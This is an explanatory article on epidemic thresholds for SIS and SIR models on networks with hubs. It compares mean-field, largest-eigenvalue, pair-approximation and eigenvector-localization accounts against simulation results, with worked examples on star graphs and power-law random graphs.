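# Epidemic thresholds on networks with hubs: largest eigenvalues, localization, and why SIS and SIR differ

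## The models and the question in dispute

An epidemic threshold is the transmission rate above which an infection spreads widely or persists in a population, and below which it soon dies out. The idea comes from mathematical epidemiology, which took much of its modern form from a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. Classical epidemic models assume a well-mixed population, in which anyone can meet anyone. Whether the infection grows then depends only on the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. It grows if R₀ is above 1 and shrinks if R₀ is below 1.

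In real networks, however, most people or computers have a few contacts, and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Around 2000, physicists began to ask how hubs affect the threshold, and whether it falls to zero as the network grows. Computer scientists and probabilists worked on the same problem, often without reading one another's work. For one of the simplest epidemic models, the published answers contradicted each other for more than a decade.

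### Contact networks and the five-node star

A contact network consists of nodes (people, machines) and links between the pairs of nodes that can infect each other. A node's degree, k, is the number of its contacts. A simple example is a star, in which one hub is in contact with four leaves that have no contact with each other. The hub has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 1.

The adjacency matrix represents the contact network as a table, with a 1 where two nodes are in contact and a 0 where they are not.

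| | Hub | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each node holds a number and replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If this multiplies every number by the same factor, the original numbers form an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor is its eigenvalue. In the star, if the hub holds 2 and each leaf holds 1, the hub's neighbours sum to 4 and each leaf's only neighbour holds 2. Every number doubles, so the eigenvalue is 2, which is the largest this matrix has. The largest eigenvalue is written Λ₁, and its eigenvector is called the principal eigenvector.

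In a star with k leaves, the leading eigenvector has entries √k on the hub and 1 on each leaf, and its eigenvalue Λ₁ is √k. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) rely heavily on this result in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. The hub carries half of the eigenvector's total squared weight, however many leaves there are. These properties matter for epidemics because one candidate for the threshold is 1/Λ₁.

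### SIS, SIR and SIRS

The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) defines three models by their transitions, which differ only in what happens after recovery.

In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a susceptible node catches the infection from each infected neighbour at rate β, so a node with three infected neighbours becomes infected at rate 3β. An infected node recovers at rate μ and can immediately be infected again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), infection and recovery happen at the same rates, but a recovered node is permanently immune, or dead. In the SIRS model, recovered nodes lose their immunity and become susceptible again at rate η, so immunity lasts 1/η on average. SIRS is the same as SIR when η is zero, and approaches SIS as η grows large.

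An infection lasts 1/μ on average. If we measure time in units of this duration, SIS and SIR each have one remaining parameter, the transmission rate λ = β/μ.

Probabilists call the SIS model the contact process, but physicists often use that name for a different model. In the physicists' version, described in Mata (2020), *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states*, an infected node picks one neighbour at random for each transmission attempt, so a node of degree k infects each neighbour at rate λ/k. This removes most of a hub's advantage. In the SIS model, a hub transmits along every link at the full rate λ, and the leaves it has infected can reinfect it after it recovers.

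### What a threshold means in a finite network

Each node in the SIS model is either susceptible or infected, so a network of N nodes has 2^N possible states. The five-node star has 32, but a network of realistic size has too many to enumerate. Once every node is susceptible, the infection cannot restart. At any moment there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that all infected nodes recover before any of them transmits, so every SIS infection on a finite network eventually dies out, whatever the value of λ.

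The time an infection takes to die out depends on λ. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras place the threshold of a finite network between two regimes. Below it, the expected survival time is of order ln N, and above it, the survival time grows like exp(N^α) for some α > 0. Below the threshold, the number of infected nodes shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time, so going from N infected nodes to one takes a time proportional to ln N. For a million nodes, ln N is about 14. With α = 1/2, exp(N^α) is e^1000, a number with 435 digits, so an infection that lasts this long is permanent in practice.

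The condition on α is loose, though, since any positive value satisfies it. In their review, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the survival time above the threshold to be exponential in N itself. The choice between the two standards matters on a network with hubs but hardly matters in a well-mixed population.

SIR needs a different definition of the threshold, because the infection uses up susceptible nodes and always ends fairly soon. The SIR threshold is the value of λ above which an outbreak from a small seed can infect a fraction of all nodes that does not shrink towards zero as N grows.

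"Zero threshold" likewise describes a trend in which the threshold of a network falls towards zero as its size N increases. Any actual network has a positive threshold. Degrees also have limits unrelated to N; the review cites Dunbar's number, which puts a person's contacts at between 100 and 200.

### Random graphs with hubs

The standard setting for the dispute is a random graph with a power-law degree distribution, in which the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−γ). With a degree exponent γ of 4, nodes of degree 20 are one-sixteenth as common as nodes of degree 10. A smaller γ means more and larger hubs. Many measured networks have exponents between 2 and 3, but most of the argument concerns values above 3.

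Such graphs are usually built with the configuration model. Each node gets a degree drawn from the distribution and that many loose link ends, which are then joined in random pairs. A refinement, the uncorrelated configuration model, forbids double links and links from a node to itself. It also caps the degree at about N^(1/2), because without a cap these prohibitions would make hubs link to one another less often than expected by chance.

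The expected number of nodes with degree above K is roughly N·K^(−(γ−1)). The largest degree is about where this number falls to one, so it is of order N^(1/(γ−1)). For γ above 3 this is smaller than N^(1/2), so the cap matters only for γ up to 3. At γ = 4 the largest degree grows as the cube root of N, so in a network with a thousand times as many nodes, the largest hub has about ten times the degree. In *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012) found that the two largest hubs had degrees 323 and 254 in one simulated network with γ = 4, 100,000 nodes and an average degree of 10.

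These figures vary from one random graph to the next. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras note that for γ above 3, the standard deviation of the largest degree grows as fast as its mean, so two networks of the same size generated by the same method can have quite different thresholds. The typical number of steps between two nodes grows only like ln N, which is called the "small-world" property.

### The heterogeneous mean-field value

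The claim that hubs can abolish the threshold grew out of a puzzle about computer viruses. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined *Virus Bulletin* records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Boot-sector and macro viruses had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although anti-virus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first report. Yet the viruses that did spread reached only a tiny fraction of computers. With an ordinary threshold, they could persist for so long at such low levels only if every one of them had a transmission rate just above it.

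The two physicists looked for the explanation in the network. They simulated SIS on networks with γ = 3 and up to 8.5 million nodes, and found no threshold. The fraction of nodes infected fell smoothly as λ fell. They calculated this fraction to be about 2·e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is the smallest degree in the network. With m = 3, this gives 7 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 0.25 per cent at λ = 0.05. Infection can therefore persist at very low levels, as it did in the virus records.

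The calculation behind this is heterogeneous mean-field theory. It keeps the degree of each node but discards the information about who is in contact with whom, as if all contacts were constantly reshuffled. Let ρₖ be the probability that a node of degree k is infected, and Θ the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. Then

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ.

The first term is recovery, and the second is infection through any of the k links. In a steady state the two balance, which gives ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ). A random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where P(k) is the share of nodes with that degree and angle brackets denote an average over all nodes. So Θ must equal the sum of kP(k)ρₖ/⟨k⟩ over all degrees. When infection is rare, ρₖ is close to λkΘ, and the condition reduces to Θ = λ(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩)Θ. Infection can sustain itself only if the factor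 in front of Θ on the right is greater than 1, and the threshold is therefore

λ = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The formula squares degree because a hub is both easier to infect and able to infect more nodes once infected. If all nodes have the same degree, the formula gives the classical result, 1/⟨k⟩. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked that case on a network with nearly equal degrees and an average degree of 6, and measured a threshold of 0.164 against a predicted 0.167.

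With a power law, ⟨k²⟩ is a sum of terms proportional to k^(2−γ). For γ up to 3, the sum grows without limit as larger hubs appear, and the threshold goes to zero. For γ above 3, the sum converges, and the same paper gives the threshold as (γ − 3)/(m(γ − 2)), where the paper's original exponent is γ − 2. At γ = 4 and m = 3, the threshold is 1/6, the same as for a network in which every node has six contacts. By this calculation, hubs have little effect on the threshold once γ is well above 3. The paper's simulations covered only the network with nearly equal degrees and the case γ = 3, so the result for γ above 3 rests on calculation alone.

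Heterogeneous mean-field theory is exact if contacts reshuffle much faster than the infection spreads. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras thought this described many human diseases better than a fixed network does. However, the theory leaves out the fact that a hub on a fixed network keeps the same neighbours, and some of those it infected are still infected when it recovers.

### Three answers for γ above 3

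Early tests of SIR were consistent with the mean-field picture. In simulations at γ = 4.5, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found a threshold that stayed finite as the network grew. For SIS on the same kind of fixed network, they concluded that the threshold goes to zero for every γ. They argued that the largest hub and its neighbours form a star that can sustain an infection by itself once λ exceeds one over the square root of the hub's degree. Since the largest degree grows with N, this value falls, and the active hub spreads infection to the rest of the network.

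Goltsev and colleagues disputed what happens just above that point. In their analysis, the infection can be confined to a finite number of nodes around a hub, and it reaches a finite fraction of the network only at higher λ. They described the change as a smooth crossover, but others took the argument to imply a finite threshold close to the heterogeneous mean-field value.

As a third answer, Lee, Shim and Noh (2012) proposed in *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks* that SIS can have a Griffiths phase. In this range of λ, infection lingers around separate hubs, and the infected fraction falls to zero much more slowly than exponentially. A persistent epidemic would then need λ to exceed a higher threshold, which stays finite for γ above 3 if the hubs have no direct contact with one another.

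Part of the disagreement is over whether activity around one hub counts as an epidemic. When γ = 4, the largest hub's degree grows as the cube root of N and is in the hundreds for a network of a million nodes. At fixed λ, the hub and its neighbours stay active for a time that grows exponentially with the hub's degree, and therefore with the cube root of N. This meets the looser survival standard, with α = 1/3, but not the stricter one. Yet the hub and its neighbours make up well under a thousandth of the million nodes, and their share shrinks as N grows. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also reported simulations at γ = 3.5 in which the number of infected nodes grew in proportion to N, so their case did not rest on the looser standard alone. The question remains open for other kinds of network. Müller and Metz (2025), in *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex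 networks*, found signs that infection near the threshold may concentrate on a small fraction of nodes when links carry infection in only one direction.

The other question is whether distant hubs can reinfect one another. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, argued that they can, through chains of ordinary nodes, and that this brings the threshold to zero for every γ. Lee, Shim and Noh (2013), in *Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold for the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Dynamics in Networks"*, answered that the effect is too weak to keep a finite fraction of nodes infected. Boguñá (2014), in *Reply to Lee et al. comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold"*, countered that this estimate includes only the hubs, whereas the nodes on the chains between them also become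 infected.

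## The view that the largest adjacency eigenvalue sets the SIS threshold

In *Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (2003), the computer scientists Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues kept the network's actual contacts, which heterogeneous mean-field theory does not. They wrote one equation for each node and concluded that the SIS threshold on any network is 1/Λ₁, where Λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. Physicists call this approach quenched mean-field theory, using "quenched" to mean that the contacts stay fixed. The journal version, *Epidemic thresholds in real networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008), presented the work as a problem in computer security, where most defences scanned individual machines for the signatures of known viruses.

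### One equation for each node

Let ρᵢ be the probability that node i is infected, and let aᵢⱼ be the entry for nodes i and j in the adjacency matrix. With time in mean recovery times, the SIS model obeys the exact equation

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ P(i susceptible and j infected).

The probability that i is susceptible and j infected equals ρⱼ minus the probability that both are infected. So the equation can also take the form

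dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ − λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ P(i and j both infected).

This does not determine ρᵢ, because the last term needs an equation of its own. The equation for pairs of nodes contains triples, the equation for triples contains groups of four, and the full set has 2^N − 1 equations. Quenched mean-field theory stops at the first step by treating the states of neighbours as independent, so that the probability of both being infected is ρᵢρⱼ. The result is

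dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ(1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ.

When infection is rare, the products ρᵢρⱼ are far smaller than the probabilities themselves. Dropping them leaves a linear equation:

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ.

The sum over neighbours multiplies the vector of infection probabilities by the adjacency matrix. If the probabilities are proportional to an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, the sum equals Λρᵢ, and each probability changes at the rate (λΛ − 1)ρᵢ. Any starting pattern is a combination of eigenvectors, and each component grows or shrinks as e^((λΛ−1)t), where Λ is its own eigenvalue. As λ rises, the component with the largest eigenvalue, Λ₁, is the first to grow. It does so once λ exceeds 1/Λ₁, which is therefore the threshold.

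In the five-node star, Λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the hub is infected with probability 0.02 and each leaf with probability 0.01. At λ = 0.6, the hub's probability changes at the rate −0.02 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.004 and each leaf's probability changes at the rate −0.01 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.002, so both grow by 20 per cent per unit of time. At λ = 0.4, both shrink by 20 per cent per unit of time.

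Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, judged the 2003 proof approximate and rederived the result with the mean-field assumption as the only approximation. In their N-intertwined model, each of the N nodes switches individually between infected and healthy, and its neighbours affect it only through their average probability of infection.

Heterogeneous mean-field theory is a special case of the same equation. If contacts constantly reshuffle, nodes i and j are in contact with probability kᵢkⱼ/(N⟨k⟩), which replaces aᵢⱼ. The new matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, whose eigenvector is the list of degrees. The reciprocal of this eigenvalue is the older threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. Both theories treat neighbours as independent and differ only in whether the contacts stay fixed.

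### A proven lower bound

That infection dies out below 1/Λ₁ can be proved without approximation. The exact equation for ρᵢ includes a term for two neighbours both being infected, which can only reduce ρᵢ. The linear equation omits this term, so it never underestimates the probability of infection. Below 1/Λ₁ its solution decays to zero, so the infection must die out too, and the true threshold cannot be lower than 1/Λ₁.

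In 2005, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, also proved how quickly this happens. They compared SIS with a process in which a node can carry several infections at once, each of which spreads and ends independently of the others. This process always contains at least as much infection as SIS, and its average follows the linear equation exactly. They found that for λ below 1/Λ₁, the mean survival time of the SIS infection is at most

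(ln N + 1)/(1 − λΛ₁).

For a million nodes and a λ of half the threshold, the limit is about 30 mean recovery times, even if every node starts infected.

The claim that infection persists above 1/Λ₁ depends on the independence assumption. Ganesh and colleagues could prove long survival only under a stronger condition. For every set of nodes up to a certain size, they divided the number of links leaving the set by the number of nodes in it, and they proved that the infection lasts very long if λ is greater than one over the smallest of these ratios. On the complete graph, where every node is linked to every other, this threshold is close to the one for fast extinction. On a star with k leaves, the two are far apart, since infection has been proved to die out fast for λ below 1/√k and to last for λ above 1.

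They narrowed the gap for the star with a separate argument. If λ = c/√k, the mean survival time grows only like ln k, however large the constant c is. On a star, λ can therefore be two or three times 1/Λ₁ and the infection can still fail to meet the definition of long survival.

Van Mieghem (2014) stressed in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* that 1/Λ₁ equals the SIS threshold only in the mean-field model and is a lower bound on it in the exact model. The bound is very close to the true threshold on the complete graph and less close on the star. It also holds for SIR, because immunity can only reduce the number of infections. Keeping λ below 1/Λ₁ therefore prevents a long, large epidemic under either model. But as Van Mieghem pointed out, the true SIS threshold could stay above zero even on networks where Λ₁ grows without limit and the bound falls to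 zero.

### How Λ₁ grows with the largest hub

To find out whether 1/Λ₁ vanishes, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras used a 2003 result by Chung, Lu and Vu on random graphs with power-law degrees. Up to constant factors, Λ₁ in a large graph of this kind is the larger of √k_max, where k_max is the largest degree, and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

For γ between 2 and 3, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows as k_max^(3−γ). This is faster than √k_max if 3 − γ is greater than 1/2, that is, if γ is below 5/2. For γ above 3, the ratio stays finite and √k_max keeps growing. The eigenvalue threshold is therefore approximately

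- 1/√k_max for γ above 5/2,
- ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ for γ between 2 and 5/2.

In the second range, the eigenvalue theory and heterogeneous mean-field theory agree. For γ between 5/2 and 3, both thresholds vanish, but at different speeds. At γ = 2.75, with the usual cap on degrees, the eigenvalue threshold falls as N^(−1/4) and the mean-field threshold as N^(−1/8). Above 3, only the eigenvalue threshold vanishes, and it does so slowly. At γ = 4 it falls as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many nodes.

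The mathematical result guarantees the square-root rule only if √k_max exceeds ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ by a factor of (ln N)². By a rough calculation, a network with γ = 4 and a smallest degree of 3 needs on the order of 10^24 nodes to meet this condition. For networks of realistic size the rule is only a guide, and researchers who compare theory with simulation compute Λ₁ numerically.

In any network, the node with the largest degree, k_max, and its neighbors form a star whose largest eigenvalue is √k_max. Adding nodes and links never lowers the largest eigenvalue, so Λ₁ is at least √k_max. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras concluded that the SIS threshold vanishes on every graph whose largest degree grows without limit, whatever its degree distribution. This includes the Erdős–Rényi random graph, which links every pair of nodes with the same probability and has essentially no hubs. Its largest degree grows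 so slowly that the threshold falls only logarithmically. Their conclusion depends on 1/Λ₁ being the threshold rather than only a lower bound on it.

Van Mieghem and colleagues also noted that 1/Λ₁ is small in a network without hubs if its nodes have many contacts, because Λ₁ is at least as large as the average degree. They thought physicists had paid too much attention to power-law networks.

### Why the star's threshold is 1/√k

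On a star, the N equations of quenched mean-field theory reduce to two. If ρ_h is the probability that the hub is infected and ρ_l the probability for each of its k leaves, then

dρ_h/dt = −ρ_h + λk(1 − ρ_h)ρ_l,

dρ_l/dt = −ρ_l + λ(1 − ρ_l)ρ_h.

Setting both rates to zero gives the steady state

ρ_h = (λ²k − 1)/(λ(1 + λk)),

ρ_l = (λ²k − 1)/(λk(1 + λ)).

Both are positive only if λ²k is greater than 1, so the threshold is 1/√k. With 400 leaves, Λ₁ is 20 and the threshold is 0.05. At that value, a hub that stays infected for one unit of time infects about 400 × 0.05 = 20 leaves. Each leaf has a chance of about 0.05 of reinfecting the hub before recovering, so together they reinfect it about once on average. At λ = 0.1, the formulas give a hub infected 73 per cent of the time and about 27 infected leaves.

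Heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts a threshold of 2/(k + 1) for a star with k leaves. With 400 leaves, this is about 0.005, a tenth of the exact lower bound. The theory assumes that links join nodes regardless of their degrees, but every link in a star joins the hub to a leaf.

### The simulations of 2010

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested the claim of a vanishing threshold on uncorrelated networks with γ = 4.5 and a smallest degree of 3. The largest degree varies widely between random networks of the same size, so they used only networks in which it equalled the average for that size. They measured the fraction of infected nodes in runs where the infection had not yet died out. Plotted against N, this fraction curved upward at values of λ where heterogeneous mean-field theory predicts no lasting infection. With an ordinary threshold, it should settle at a constant as N grows for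 λ above the threshold and keep falling for λ below it.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest λ. At λ = 0.03 the curve was a straight line only because a surviving run has at least one infected node. By the star calculation, an infection at this rate needs a hub with more than 1,100 contacts, and at γ = 4.5 such hubs appear in networks of roughly a billion nodes. The simulations therefore support a falling threshold over the sizes they covered, but the claim about every λ above zero is an extrapolation.

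A second set of runs tested whether the largest hub was responsible. In networks of a million nodes with γ = 4.5 and λ = 0.1, the infected fraction was higher where the largest hub had more contacts. The two physicists then compared networks with γ = 3.5 to isolated stars with the same largest degree, at values of λ below 0.138, the heterogeneous mean-field threshold. When k_max was below 1/λ², surviving runs on the network and the star had similar numbers of infected nodes. Above that point, the number grew in proportion to k_max on the star, but as k_max^2.5 on the network, which at this γ is proportional to N. The two diverge where the hub calculation predicts, which is good evidence that the hub starts the spread. The theory covers only the first stage of growth, and the support for the step from an active hub to a finite fraction of the network comes from these simulations.

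Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues had by then extended the eigenvalue view further. According to Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) argued that 1/Λ₁ is the threshold for all epidemic processes. The SIR simulations in the same 2010 paper contradicted this.

### Keeping the correlation between neighbours

If 1/Λ₁ is not exact for SIS, the fault must lie in the independence assumption. Mata and Ferreira (2013), in *Pair quenched mean-field theory for the susceptible-infected-susceptible model on complex networks*, kept the equations for pairs of neighbours and made their approximation one step later. For a chain of three nodes i, j and l, they assumed that i and l are independent once the state of the middle node is given:

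P(i, j, l) ≈ P(i, j) P(j, l)/P(j).

Near the threshold, their equations then imply that two neighbours are both infected with probability

λ(ρᵢ + ρⱼ)/(2 + 2λ).

If the two nodes were infected independently, this probability would be ρᵢρⱼ. When each node is infected with probability 0.001 and λ is 0.1, that product is one in a million, and the pair formula gives about 90 times as much. When infection is rare and two neighbours are infected at the same time, usually one has infected the other. The pair term is therefore of the same order as ρ, and it was a mistake to drop it in the earlier derivation.

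Putting the pair formula back into the exact equation gives a new linear equation, dρᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Lᵢⱼρⱼ, with the matrix

Lᵢⱼ = −(1 + λ²kᵢ/(2λ + 2))δᵢⱼ + (λ(2 + λ)/(2λ + 2))aᵢⱼ.

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same node and 0 otherwise. This matrix of growth rates is called a Jacobian, and the threshold is the λ at which its largest eigenvalue is zero. In the simpler theory, the Jacobian is −δᵢⱼ + λaᵢⱼ. The main change for a hub is the added term λ²kᵢ/(2λ + 2), which acts like a faster recovery and accounts for transmissions that have no effect because the hub is already infected. For a hub with 400 contacts at λ = 0.05, the term is 0.48, so the hub in effect recovers almost one and a half times as fast.

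On a star, the largest eigenvalue is zero when

(2 + 2λ + λ²k)(2 + 2λ + λ²) = λ²k(2 + λ)².

For large k, λ is small, and the condition reduces to 2(2 + λ²k) = 4λ²k, or λ²k = 2. The threshold is about √(2/k) instead of 1/√k. The full solution is (√(2k − 1) + 1)/(k − 1), which for 400 leaves gives a threshold of 0.073 instead of 0.05. Mata and Ferreira also joined the leaves of a star in a ring, so that each leaf had two neighbours besides the hub. For large k this hardly changed the threshold, which suggests that links among a hub's contacts matter little compared with the hub itself.

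### Comparison with quasi-stationary simulations

An SIS simulation close to the threshold soon dies out, so runs that last long enough to measure are rare. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, avoided this with the quasi-stationary method. Whenever the infection died out, they restarted it from a state that the same run had passed through earlier. They then measured the susceptibility,

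χ = N(⟨ρ²⟩ − ⟨ρ⟩²)/⟨ρ⟩,

where ρ is the infected fraction and the brackets denote averages over time. It measures how strongly the infected fraction fluctuates, and they took the λ at which it peaks as the threshold. On networks with constantly reshuffled contacts, where heterogeneous mean-field theory is exact, the peak was very close to the predicted value.

On fixed networks, 1/Λ₁ usually tracked how the threshold changed with network size but underestimated its value. On stars, where 1/Λ₁ is 1/√k, the peak was at about 1.5/√k. A year later, Mata and Ferreira compared the pair approximation with simulations of the same kind and found that it removed most of the error.

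| Network | Gap between simulation and 1/Λ₁ | Gap between simulation and pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has degree 6 | about 22% | about 1% |
| Star | about 50% | under 5% |
| Power law, γ = 2.25 | small | slightly smaller |
| Power law, γ = 2.75 | about 30% | under 8% |
| Power law, γ = 3.5, lower of two peaks | about 40% | under 10% |

In the first of these networks, the simulated threshold was 0.203, close to the pair value of 1/(6 − 1) = 0.2 but above the simpler value of 1/6 = 0.167. The independence assumption therefore causes a noticeable error even without hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's lower value of 0.164 may partly reflect the slightly unequal degrees in their network.

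At γ = 3.5, small networks had one susceptibility peak, close to the heterogeneous mean-field value. In the largest networks, a second, more rounded peak appeared at lower λ and moved towards zero roughly as 1/Λ₁ as N grew. Ferreira and colleagues attributed the lower peak to the largest hub and its contacts, and the higher one to the most densely connected group of nodes becoming infected together. They expected the lower peak to dominate in very large networks, but lacked the computing power to simulate them. The pair approximation reproduces only the lower peak. The lower peak also does not show whether infection around the hub reaches the rest of the network, which is the subject of Goltsev and colleagues' localization argument.

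Correcting for correlations does not always lead to a vanishing threshold. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the Dynamic Correlation Problem of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Networks*, grouped nodes by degree, allowed for the fact that infected nodes tend to have infected neighbours, and obtained the threshold

⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

This threshold is nonzero for γ above 3; at γ = 4 with a smallest degree of 3, it is about 0.2. Their formula for the infected fraction matched simulations at γ = 4.5 on networks of 100,000 nodes, and their threshold was more accurate than 1/Λ₁ on Erdős–Rényi graphs and at γ = 2.7. But they did not compare thresholds on power-law networks with γ above 3, where the two theories differ on whether the threshold vanishes. They also assumed that a susceptible node's contacts are equally likely to be infected regardless of the node's degree. Like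 heterogeneous mean-field theory, this assumption ignores the reinfection of a recovered hub by contacts it infected.

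## The view that a localized eigenvector makes the eigenvalue threshold misleading

Goltsev and colleagues accepted the equations of quenched mean-field theory and the threshold 1/Λ₁ that follows from them. They showed that the principal eigenvector determines whether the infection reaches a finite fraction of the network when λ is only slightly above this threshold. The usual assumption had been that it does. If nearly all of the eigenvector's weight is on one hub and its contacts, the infected fraction of a large network stays close to zero until λ is higher.

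### The infected fraction just above 1/Λ₁

Let fᵢ be the entry of the principal eigenvector at node i, scaled so that the squares of all entries sum to 1. In a steady state, quenched mean-field theory requires

ρᵢ = λ(1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ.

Just above 1/Λ₁, only the component along the principal eigenvector can grow. The infection probabilities are therefore nearly proportional to its entries, so that ρᵢ ≈ cfᵢ for some small number c. The sum over neighbours is then Λ₁cfᵢ, and the condition becomes

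cfᵢ = λΛ₁cfᵢ − λΛ₁c²fᵢ².

Now multiply both sides by fᵢ and add up over all nodes. Because the squares sum to 1, this gives c = λΛ₁c − λΛ₁c²Σfᵢ³. With λΛ₁ close to 1, c is approximately (λΛ₁ − 1)/Σfᵢ³. The infected fraction ρ is the average of cfᵢ over the N nodes, so

ρ ≈ α₁(λΛ₁ − 1), where α₁ = Σfᵢ/(N Σfᵢ³).

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues also credit this result to Van Mieghem. The result requires a gap between the largest eigenvalue and the second largest, Λ₂. If the two are close, the second eigenvector starts to contribute almost immediately.

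If the eigenvector is 1/√N on every node, α₁ is 1, and raising λ to 10 per cent above 1/Λ₁ infects about 10 per cent of the network. If the weight is spread evenly over M nodes and the rest have none, α₁ is M/N. With M = 10, the same λ infects one node on average, whether the network has a thousand nodes or a billion. For a fixed M, α₁ is of order 1/N, so the infected fraction vanishes as the network grows.

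Goltsev and colleagues measured this concentration with the inverse participation ratio, Σfᵢ⁴. It equals 1/N for an eigenvector spread evenly over the whole network, 1/M for one spread evenly over M nodes, and 1 for one confined to a single node. They called an eigenvector localized if the ratio tends to a positive value as N grows, and delocalized if it tends to zero.

For a star with k leaves, the hub's entry is 1/√2 and each leaf's is 1/√(2k). The inverse participation ratio is (1 + 1/k)/4, which is close to 1/4 for any large star. But the leaves' entries are small and numerous, and Nα₁ is exactly 2√k. With λ 10 per cent above the threshold, a star with 400 leaves has about 4 infected nodes, or 1 per cent of the total, and one with 40,000 leaves has about 40, or 0.1 per cent.

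The original argument described the disease as confined to a finite number of nodes. Liu and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Network localization is unalterable by infections in bursts*, corrected this detail by pointing out that on a star the number of infected nodes grows as √N while the infected fraction goes to zero. They doubted that any network keeps the number finite in mean-field theory. However, Ganesh and colleagues' result on survival times for the star shows that a growing number of infected nodes does not guarantee a lasting infection.

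Liu and Van Mieghem also tried to break the localization. In their variant of SIS, at regular intervals, every infected node infects all its healthy neighbours at once. If the hub of a star is infected at the time of a burst, every leaf becomes infected. The average infected fraction just after a burst still goes to zero, because for large Λ₁ the bursts raise α₁ only by a factor of about 2 ln Λ₁. Their calculation uses mean-field theory, and they regarded localization beyond it as an open problem.

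### A hub in a tree

In a network, the hub's contacts have further contacts, and the infection might spread further through them. Goltsev and colleagues examined this with an infinite tree in which one hub has q contacts and every other node has B + 1. An infection that reaches an ordinary node can therefore continue along B new links.

They looked for an eigenvector whose entries shrink by a constant factor a with each step away from the hub. At the hub, the eigenvalue equation gives Λ = q/a. At any other node, one neighbour is nearer the hub and B are farther from it, so Λ = a + B/a. The two expressions agree if a² = q − B, and the eigenvalue is

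Λ₁ = q/√(q − B).

With B = 0 this is the star's value, √q. The tree also has an eigenvector with equal entries everywhere, whose eigenvalue is B + 1. The hub's eigenvector is the principal one only if its eigenvalue is larger, which requires

q > B(B + 1).

A hub needs more contacts to dominate the spectrum when the nodes around it have more contacts. In a tree whose ordinary nodes have 3 contacts each, the hub needs more than 6. If the ordinary nodes have 10 each, it needs more than 90.

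A large random graph looks like a tree around any node, so the formula still applies, with B = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1. For their networks with γ = 4, 100,000 nodes and an average degree of 10, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ was about 14.1. The largest delocalized eigenvalue was about 15, and by the formula a hub needs a degree of about 214 for its eigenvalue to exceed that. In the network whose largest hub had degree 323, the prediction was close to the computed values.

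| Quantity | Tree formula | Computed from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Λ₁ | 18.35 | 18.47 |
| Inverse participation ratio | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| α₁ | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |

At 10 per cent above 1/Λ₁, an α₁ of 0.0017 means about 17 infected nodes out of 100,000. The infection is centred on the hub but extends a few steps beyond its contacts, where most of the infected nodes are. In the tree solution, the hub and its contacts hold 98 per cent of the eigenvector's squared weight but only about 27 per cent of the sum of its entries, and the expected number of infected nodes depends on that sum.

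The second eigenvector in this network was localized on the hub with degree 254, and the third, with an eigenvalue of about 15.3, was the first delocalized one. The theory predicts local infection around the largest hub from λ = 0.054, local infection around the degree-254 hub from about 0.061, and wider spread from about 0.065. The heterogeneous mean-field threshold is higher, at 0.071. The first two eigenvectors described the infected fraction well near 1/Λ₁, and adding the third improved the fit over a wider range.

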